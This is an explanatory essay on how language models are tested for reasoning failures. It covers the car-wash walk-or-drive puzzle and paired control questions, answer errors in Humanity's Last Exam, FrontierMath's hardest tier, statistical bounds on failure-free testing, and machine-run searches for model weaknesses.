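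The most plausible alternative reading is that the car is already at the car wash, in which case walking makes sense. Claude Opus 4.5 may have read the question that way when it suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

But most wrong answers show no evidence of this reading. Jo sorted the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that in about 70% the model treated the question as one about distance, and in another 20% or so it added environmental reasons for walking. In the remaining 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

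Jo also tried a prompt that ruled out the alternative reading by stating that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. Sonnet 4.5 then answered "drive" in 6 of 20 attempts, up from none. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of its failures, but it can't explain the remaining 14.

Hay says the models that fail are usually small or have their "thinking" mode turned off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

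### An earlier puzzle about Alice

A similar puzzle had circulated since 2024. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister. Most of the models answered correctly less than 40% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from almost zero to almost 100% depending on the numbers used, although the puzzle required the same reasoning each time.

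Their control versions described the same family but asked a different question. Models that had failed the original did well when asked how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. They could therefore do the addition and count Alice as a girl, so the difficulty was in taking the brother's perspective.

The puzzle also shows that a model can learn to solve a published question without learning to solve close variants of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the puzzle and solved it almost every time, but did badly on a close variant with both Alice and a brother named Bob, which the researchers had not yet released. They suspect that the original puzzle was in Claude's training data. When they trained a small Llama model on the original, it also learnt to solve that version but failed the variant.

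Reasoning models did better on newer variants, but unevenly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of competition math problems but 58.8% on a version of the puzzle about friends. o1-preview and o3-mini were more consistent.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer "drive" because it took into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. The second case is a response bias, like the one behind LLaMA2-70B's perfect scores on faux pas stories.

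In a control version of the question, the user is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car is no longer needed, so the better answer is to walk. A model that accounts for whether the car is needed should change its answer, while a model that always favours driving will still answer "drive".

Li and colleagues call the original question Active, because the hidden condition applies, and the control version Removed. They then measure how often a model chooses the action that the condition would require, which here is driving. That rate is p_A on Active questions and p_R on Removed questions. The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

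S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always changes its answer correctly and 0 for any model that ignores the condition, whichever answer it prefers. Selective balanced accuracy, or SBA, puts the same information on the scale of an ordinary accuracy score, by averaging the model's accuracy on the two versions:

SBA = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2

A model can make two kinds of error. Under-activation, UA = 1 − p_A, is missing the condition when it applies, as in the viral failure. Over-activation, OA = p_R, is acting on the condition when it is absent. Subtracting SBA from p_A shows how far a test made only of Active questions flatters a model:

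p_A − SBA = p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A)) = ½(OA − UA)

The Active score is therefore too high whenever a model over-applies conditions more often than it misses them. The table compares three invented models with Claude Opus 4.6, which Li and colleagues tested on 100 question pairs.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | SBA | p_A − SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always notices the condition | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
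| Always says drive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Always says walk | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |

Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so its UA is zero. Its Active score exceeds its SBA by 0.09, which is half of its OA of 0.18.

### Building CORE-100

Good pairs are hard to write. Li and colleagues first wrote a broad set of 500 prompts, which they call HOB. Its car wash question was about washing the car before a road trip, while the control was about a gift card for a friend's birthday, so the two versions differed in more than whether the car was needed. When they audited 100 of the HOB pairs, only four met the standard they later adopted.

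They then built CORE-100, whose 100 pairs differ in length by no more than two words. In one pair the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The hidden conditions fall into five families:

- Presence: something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means can't do the job.
- Validity: something makes the plan unworkable, such as a flat tyre on the car.
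- Scope: the place doesn't offer the service.
- Procedure: a step is missing, or the place is closed.

Li and colleagues used human ratings to decide which pairs to keep. Five people rated each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and within a round nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and the preferred action had to reverse between Active and Removed. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. After seeing the ratings, Li and colleagues lowered the minimum score for natural wording because the original minimum would have excluded every scenario. They fixed the final rules before querying any model.

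The car wash scenario itself did not make it into CORE-100. It was one of 15 that failed validation even after a rewrite.

The raters chose the action required by the condition in 96.5% of their Active ratings and 9.8% of their Removed ratings, which gives a human selectivity of 0.867. A selection effect raises this figure. Scenarios were kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so human selectivity could not have been below 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), however confusing the rejected scenarios were. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is optimistic, and a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower.

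### What pairing does to the scores

Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two labeled options. The table shows six of the models, with 95% confidence intervals for selectivity.

| | SBA | Selectivity S | p_A | p_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.938 | 0.876 (0.82–0.92) | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.921 | 0.843 (0.78–0.90) | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.913 | 0.826 (0.75–0.89) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
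| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.908 | 0.816 (0.74–0.89) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.805 | 0.610 (0.52–0.70) | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.705 | 0.410 (0.31–0.51) | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Human raters | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so the Active score overstated every model's performance. Opus 4.6 had the best Active score but only the fourth-best SBA. This drop in rank is weak evidence of a real difference, because Opus led DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini on Active questions by less than one percentage point, and its range for selectivity overlaps with those of all three models that overtook it. The evidence is firmer for GPT-5.4, which answered 92% of Active questions correctly but had much lower selectivity than the leading models.

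Selectivity weights the two kinds of error equally, although one is often worse for the user. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card makes an unnecessary drive but still gets the card, whereas someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. A cautious adviser could reasonably accept some over-activation to avoid the worse error. But the pairs are meant to measure whether a model detects when the condition applies, and needless caution is evidence that it doesn't.

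The viral failure also persisted. Across the ten models, accuracy on Active questions was 73% for presence conditions and at least 92% for every other family. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. There were only 16 presence scenarios, but the models differed widely on them. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, while GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of its answers.

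Pairing also revealed a problem with automatic marking. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 120 answers to Removed questions using notes that described the original hidden condition. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong. It agreed with the official marking every time when the notes gave only the question and its correct answer. The faulty notes would have made models look far more prone to over-activation than they were.

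### Moving the car wash further away

A pair shows whether the answer changes, but not how close it came to changing. For seven open models, Li and colleagues could read the probability of each answer directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, where no car is needed. Their score at distance d is

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

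A positive score means the model favours walking. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would be negative and nearly the same at every distance. If it treated the need as one more consideration, the car wash curve would look like the coffee curve shifted down by a roughly constant amount.

All seven models followed the second pattern. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores are logarithms of the odds in favour of walking, which were about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The change of errand greatly reduced the odds, but the model still strongly favoured walking.

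| Model | Shortest tested distance at which it drives for coffee | Same for the car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B chose driving to the car wash even at 10 metres. Li and colleagues do not credit it with noticing the condition, because its car wash curve still fell with distance and its initial preference for walking was weak. This standard seems too strict, since at 100 metres the model would walk for coffee and drive to the car wash, and so would pass a paired test. Even a model that had recognized the condition might become more confident about driving as the distance grew.

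The model's other results are a better reason for doubt. It chose "drive" in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, and 48% of its answers to CORE-100's presence questions were correct. The sweeps measured its preference before it had written anything, so its success in them may depend on that format.

### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

Almost any model can state that a car must be at the car wash to get washed. After Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This is evidence that Sonnet knew the car had to be there, by Branwen's principle that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge. But the follow-up question drew attention to the problem, so the corrections don't show that Sonnet could notice the requirement unaided.

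*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that contain an impossible step among numbers and practical details. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies the problem and declines to carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 54.8%, and 8 of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the time. Requests with more distracting numbers had lower pass rates.

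Wu and colleagues took requests that a strong model had handled well, rewrote them repeatedly, and kept versions that it failed, so these rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

In many failures, the model pointed out the problem and then went along with the request. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognized the trap and refused. Including those cases, based on the other published rates, lowers the figure to about 56%, which is still a large share.

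To test whether the knowledge was available, the researchers changed the prompts that four of the models had complied with despite noticing the problem. When they removed the task and asked only about the relevant fact, every model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Pointing out the trap worked about as well. They conclude that the original framing suppressed knowledge the models already had.

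That conclusion is convincing for the failures they retested, but those are the easiest cases, because the models had already shown that they recognized the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, the retest covered 13.2% of the benchmark and left out the 41.1% that Wu and colleagues counted as hard failures. In most of those, the model apparently never mentioned the problem. It may well have had the knowledge there too, and asking it for the bare fact would be the natural way to find out.

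### Prompts that seem to fix the failure

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt might help. In his first experiment, Jo told Sonnet 4.5 to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering, a method called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. Its accuracy on the car wash question rose from zero to 85%. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

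Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and inside the prompt of an interview-coaching product. That prompt had more than 60 lines, including instructions to play a job candidate, lead with specifics and keep most answers short.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
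| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 100 of 100 |
| STAR inside the long prompt, first candidate profile | Not tested | 0 of 20 |
| STAR inside the long prompt, second candidate profile | Not tested | 6 of 20 |

Jo thinks the long prompt made the model commit to an answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, Sonnet began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That trial illustrates Jo's idea well, but it doesn't match the worst result in the table, where none of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned the condition. In those trials, the reasoning seems to have failed altogether or never taken place. There is also no test of Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it's unclear how much of its perfect score came from STAR and how much from the newer model.

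Neither experiment included the gift card question, so the same improvement could have come from an instruction that made Sonnet favour driving on every errand. Wu and colleagues' evidence has a similar gap. They raised pass rates on SaliTrap by telling models to check first whether a task was feasible, but every task in the set was impossible, so the scores can't show whether the models had also begun to object to sensible requests.

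Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 questions. The prompts asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04.

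Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on Active questions but raised its over-activation by about five percentage points. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that an important resource was missing, did more harm. It raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 31 points but left its Active accuracy almost unchanged, so a test without controls would not have shown the harm.

An overall score can also hide how a prompt affects different kinds of questions. On the earlier HOB set, where a question counted as correct only if all ten attempts succeeded, listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score on the questions with a hidden condition fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the questions without one.

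CORE-100's format may have made the prompts look less useful than they are, because models had to give their choice on the first line even though the prompts instructed them to reason before answering. A model that doesn't reason privately before replying has to commit to an answer before carrying out the steps, and Jo blames this order for the failures in the long prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only model that a prompt reliably helped, does reason before replying. Running the same pairs with the answer on the last line would show whether the order mattered, and adding Jo's STAR prompt would show whether its benefit holds up on the control version.

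### Newer models and the famous wording

Newer models usually get the original question right. Opper now runs a service in which several models answer the same question. In one session, all six models, including GPT-5.4, answered "drive" (Opper's *I want to wash my car*). In another, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same answer.

By then the models had had many chances to encounter the question. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, cited articles about the test and said that most AI models fail it. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question". Danilevsky told IBM that people could no longer use the example to catch a model because it was on Reddit and "it's been learned".

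A model that has only learnt to associate the car wash with driving should also recommend driving there for a gift card, so asking both questions would be a quick check. GPT-5.4's results already give a reason to be careful, since it answered the famous question correctly in Opper's session but was right less than half the time on CORE-100's less familiar presence questions.

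## Expert questions for the strongest models, and what a failed search shows

As models improve, a person with ordinary knowledge needs more tries to find each failure, and a growing share of the apparent failures are mistakes in the question or its official answer. Test makers have responded by recruiting experts to write questions that few other people could answer.

The best-known result is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Each submitted a question with its answer and a full explanation, and the organisers then tested the question on leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude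 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, and organisers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 questions for the public exam. They kept others private to check whether developers were tuning their models to the public ones. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

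GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These models were used to filter the questions, which partly explains their low scores. They scored above zero largely because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. DeepSeek R1 was not used in the filtering, so its score of only 8.5% on the questions without images is better evidence that the exam was hard for models of the time.

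Scores have since risen substantially. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in Scale AI's figures for May 2026 with 46.4%, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. In September 2026 the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it. The rise from 46% to 80% reflects both better models and a different selection of questions, so it doesn't measure progress by itself.

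### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked as failing. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and never gives one of the wrong official answers. It fails 190 sound questions and is marked as failing all 50 faulty ones. The filter keeps these 240 questions, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% of those submitted to 21% of those kept.

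If a share e of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the model answers a share a of the sound ones correctly, the faulty share of the questions kept is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

This share grows as the model improves, even if contributors are as careful as before.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
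| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

HLE's reviewers caught some of these mistakes, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every explanation. Reviewers could skip a full check if it would take more than five minutes, according to the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

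In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question.

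The exam's organisers responded by running their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, if they counted a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer objected. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases only one person knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't easily confirm. These are fair objections to the 29% figure, but 18% is still a lot of doubtful answers. The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

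A low rate of mistakes among the original attempts would be enough to produce that. If 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that got past the models had wrong answers, those roughly 2,000 questions would be under 3% of the 70,000 attempts.

A later, harsher check of the whole exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, since the check also looked for faults such as ambiguous wording and flawed explanations. On the questions where the wording or official answer had been wrong, eight leading models gained 30 to 40 percentage points after the revision. This suggests that correct answers had often been marked wrong. However, models also helped to check the questions and propose corrections, so some of the new answers may have moved towards what models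 tend to say, even though human experts made the final decisions.

### Thirty mathematicians against o4-mini

Mathematics makes it easier to settle who is right. The research group Epoch AI collects difficult problems for its FrontierMath benchmark and wanted a fourth, hardest tier of research-level problems. To finish the set, it invited mathematicians to Berkeley on May 17 and 18, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*. The mathematicians tested their problems against OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

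Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, lists the rules. A problem needed a definite answer that a computer could check, such as a large integer. It had to be "guessproof", so that anyone who found the answer had almost certainly reasoned through the mathematics. If the solution needed heavy computation, the writer had to supply programs that found the answer within an hour on ordinary hardware. Participants received a $1,500 stipend, plus $7,500 for each problem they wrote that o4-mini couldn't solve.

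Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that about 30 mathematicians worked in groups for two days and found ten problems that o4-mini failed to solve. That is about six days of expert time per problem, not counting the preparation many of them had done beforehand, whereas ANLI's crowd workers typically needed a few minutes per failure. The published accounts don't include the number of problems o4-mini solved, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

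Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave o4-mini a problem he considered suitable for a PhD. He watched it read the relevant literature, try a simpler version and reach a correct solution in about ten minutes. "That's what a scientist does," Ono told Scientific American. "That's frightening." Yang Hui He, another mathematician, compared the model to a very good graduate student, but warned of what he called "proof by intimidation": it wrote with such confidence that people might trust it too much.

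Asok's account is less enthusiastic. Most participants didn't know at first which problems would be hard for a model, and spent most of the first day finding out. The models were good at finding papers and applying standard methods. In geometry and topology, participants saw no aptitude for geometric reasoning, and noted that the models couldn't draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams. Sometimes a model got the right answer only because a much easier, related problem had the same answer. Many participants said that even if a model solved their problems, they would not call it understanding.

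These accounts come from people with particular interests. Ono also worked for Epoch AI as a freelance consultant, and the meeting attracted mathematicians who were already curious about AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and also made the model that the mathematicians were trying to defeat.

### Can experts still write problems that models fail?

The organisers had told participants to aim for problems that future models would also find difficult, but the problems stayed difficult for less than sixteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems used for scoring, or 13%. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, or 31%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of the tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.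 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.2 Pro's results suggest that the company's models had not trained on them. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

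Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found issues with two of these problems that had affected earlier scores. One issue was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers.

In June 2026, experts could still write new problems that models failed. That month, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of First Proof. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score may well be higher now. Claude Fable 5.2 still misses about 200 of the 1,000 questions on HLE-Diamond, though the official answers to some of those may be wrong.

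Epoch AI has meanwhile turned to unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and models must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. There is no answer key that could contain errors, although a formal statement may fail to capture the problem its writer had in mind. But a model's failure is little evidence that it lacks an ability people have, because no person had solved these problems either.

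### A kind of reasoning, or only difficulty?

A question can be extremely hard without testing any particular kind of reasoning. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. Someone who has never studied the anatomy can't work out the number by reasoning, so a wrong answer is evidence of a missing fact. To find questions like this, the exam's organisers compared models with and without web search. They reviewed questions that a model could answer only with search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

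Research mathematics mixes knowledge and reasoning more closely. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early comment on the benchmark, noted that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems with the help of Python, yet as far as its writer knew couldn't solve one recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems need little advanced theory but considerable ingenuity. This suggests o3-mini owed much of its FrontierMath score to knowing advanced methods. The format may explain part of the gap, because Olympiad problems usually require a proof, while FrontierMath needs only a final answer.

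To find out which ability is missing, a tester has to change the problem and ask again. Asok describes two changes that participants tried. In combinatorics, models still couldn't solve problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even after participants gave them the relevant literature or the correct first steps. Missing knowledge can't easily explain those failures. In algebraic geometry, restating a problem in the language of commutative rings could change how a model responded, although specialists translate between the two languages fairly easily. Neither was a controlled experiment, but each reveals more about the models' reasoning than the ten unsolved problems do alone.

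### What 300 correct answers rule out

Suppose that testers ask a model n questions and find no failures. If the questions are independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Thirty tries without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, and 300 give about 1%. A model that failed 1% of such questions would answer all 300 without a failure about one time in 20.

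A model within this bound can still make many mistakes. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, but it would make about 5,000 mistakes in a million answers. If the testers find one failure in 300 questions, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation treats every try as a fresh draw, but people don't search like that. A tester who has thought of a trick with dates will try several versions of it, and if the model handles the first it will probably handle the others. Survey researchers have a rule of thumb for repeated observations of this sort. If each tester makes m tries, and the results of one person's tries have correlation ρ, then n tries are worth about

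n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 testers, ten tries each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 tries are worth about 81, and the upper bound becomes 3.7% instead of 1%. If each person's ten tries were really one idea in ten forms, they would be worth 30, and the bound would be 10%.

Testers influence each other too. At the Berkeley meeting, groups told each other about problems the model had solved, and Asok mentions an "echo effect". The mathematicians also worked under the same rules and had similar training, so even 30 could overstate how many independent ideas they had.

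The bound applies only to the kinds of question testers write, so more tries can't make up for kinds they don't think to ask. Suppose a model fails half of all questions that require it to track a false belief, but only one in 500 of the testers' questions requires this. Each try then has a 0.1% chance of finding such a failure, so 300 tries will miss the weakness about 74% of the time. To bound the failure rate for one ability, testers should count only the questions that need it. If they spread 300 tries evenly over ten abilities and find no failures, the upper bound for each ability is about 10%, because each gets only 30 tries.

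Skilled testers trying to defeat a model may make it fail more often than ordinary users would, so it is more reassuring when they find no failures. But experts also overlook simple questions. If asked to write problems at the limit of human knowledge, they would probably not include one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

### Searches run by machines

Models can write far more questions than people can, and several methods now use them to search. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, describe a method with these steps:

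1. The researchers give the target model an existing set of questions and record its answers and written reasoning.
2. A second model, the profiler, studies the results, proposes a weakness and writes new questions that should expose it.
3. The method keeps varied questions that the target gets wrong.
4. Another program groups the questions and describes in words what each group has in common.

The method found hundreds of suspected weaknesses, such as o3-mini's trouble with legal questions that contain many hypotheticals. The profiler wrote harder legal questions when it could read the target's reasoning, which resembles how a human interviewer follows up on a wrong answer. Wrong official answers are a more serious problem here, because the profiler writes the questions and a model judges the replies.

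Brown and colleagues' forecasting test partly avoids this, since it needs no official answers. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If a model gives 50% for the first event and 40% for the second given the first, it should give 20% for both. Any other number is a mistake, whatever happens. The search found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. As a profiler, DeepSeek-R1 drew out nearly twice as much inconsistency from GPT-4o as Llama 3.1 70B did, so a machine search may also fail because the searcher is weak.

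Another approach looks for questions that a model answers correctly about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, call it dynamic boundary evaluation. It uses a simpler form of the item response formula behind AdvScore, in which every question has the same discriminability. These questions are the most useful for placing the model on the difficulty scale, because the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering correctly. An answer to a question the model gets right 50% of the time carries more than eight times as much information as an answer to one it gets right 97% of the time.

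Wang and colleagues first ask nine reference models each question 40 times to estimate its difficulty. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, a search program combines simple requests with complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. It scores each result by

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|

where p̂ is the measured pass rate, so it favours questions near the boundary. A search of this kind doesn't end with "no failures found", since it keeps making the task harder until the model passes only about half the time.

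The tests cover refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones by mistake, following detailed instructions and keeping to a correct answer under pressure. Each of the four has a single scale. If a model is strong overall but lacks one specific ability, the scale will hide that gap by averaging, as aggregate accuracy does. The gap might still show up as a group of supposedly easy questions that the model keeps failing.

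A third method searches for inputs on which two models disagree. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used it on nine models from the period of GPT-2 and earlier. They looked for pairs of sentences where two models disagreed about which was more likely to occur, and asked 100 native English speakers to judge. GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." Another model, ELECTRA, rated the sentence about rust as more likely, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

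The nine models looked equally good on randomly chosen pairs, but the pairs they disagreed on revealed clear differences. Even a weak model could help expose a strong one's mistakes. When exactly one of two possible answers is right, a disagreement guarantees that one model is wrong, and people have to judge only the cases the search picks out. Choosing cases by disagreement can expose either model's mistakes, so it is also fairer than keeping only the cases that one model fails, which distorts rankings.

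The method can't find errors that both models make in the same way. If two models are each 95% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 1.7% of questions, which is about a third of each model's mistakes. On questions with two options, all of these shared mistakes would stay hidden.

People still have to settle what the right answer is. HLE's history shows how hard this is when a question is at the limit of expert knowledge and models supply both the challenge and the correction. For everyday questions, the difficulty is establishing whether people find the question clear and agree on an answer, which requires a human baseline.

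People also widen the search. Task elicitation starts from an existing benchmark, and dynamic boundary evaluation combines requests and complications from its designers' lists. Either method might find many variations on a known weakness and miss an ability that the starting material never required. Kévin's car wash question came from outside any such list, and the gift card version came from researchers who wondered whether models were answering "drive" for the right reason.
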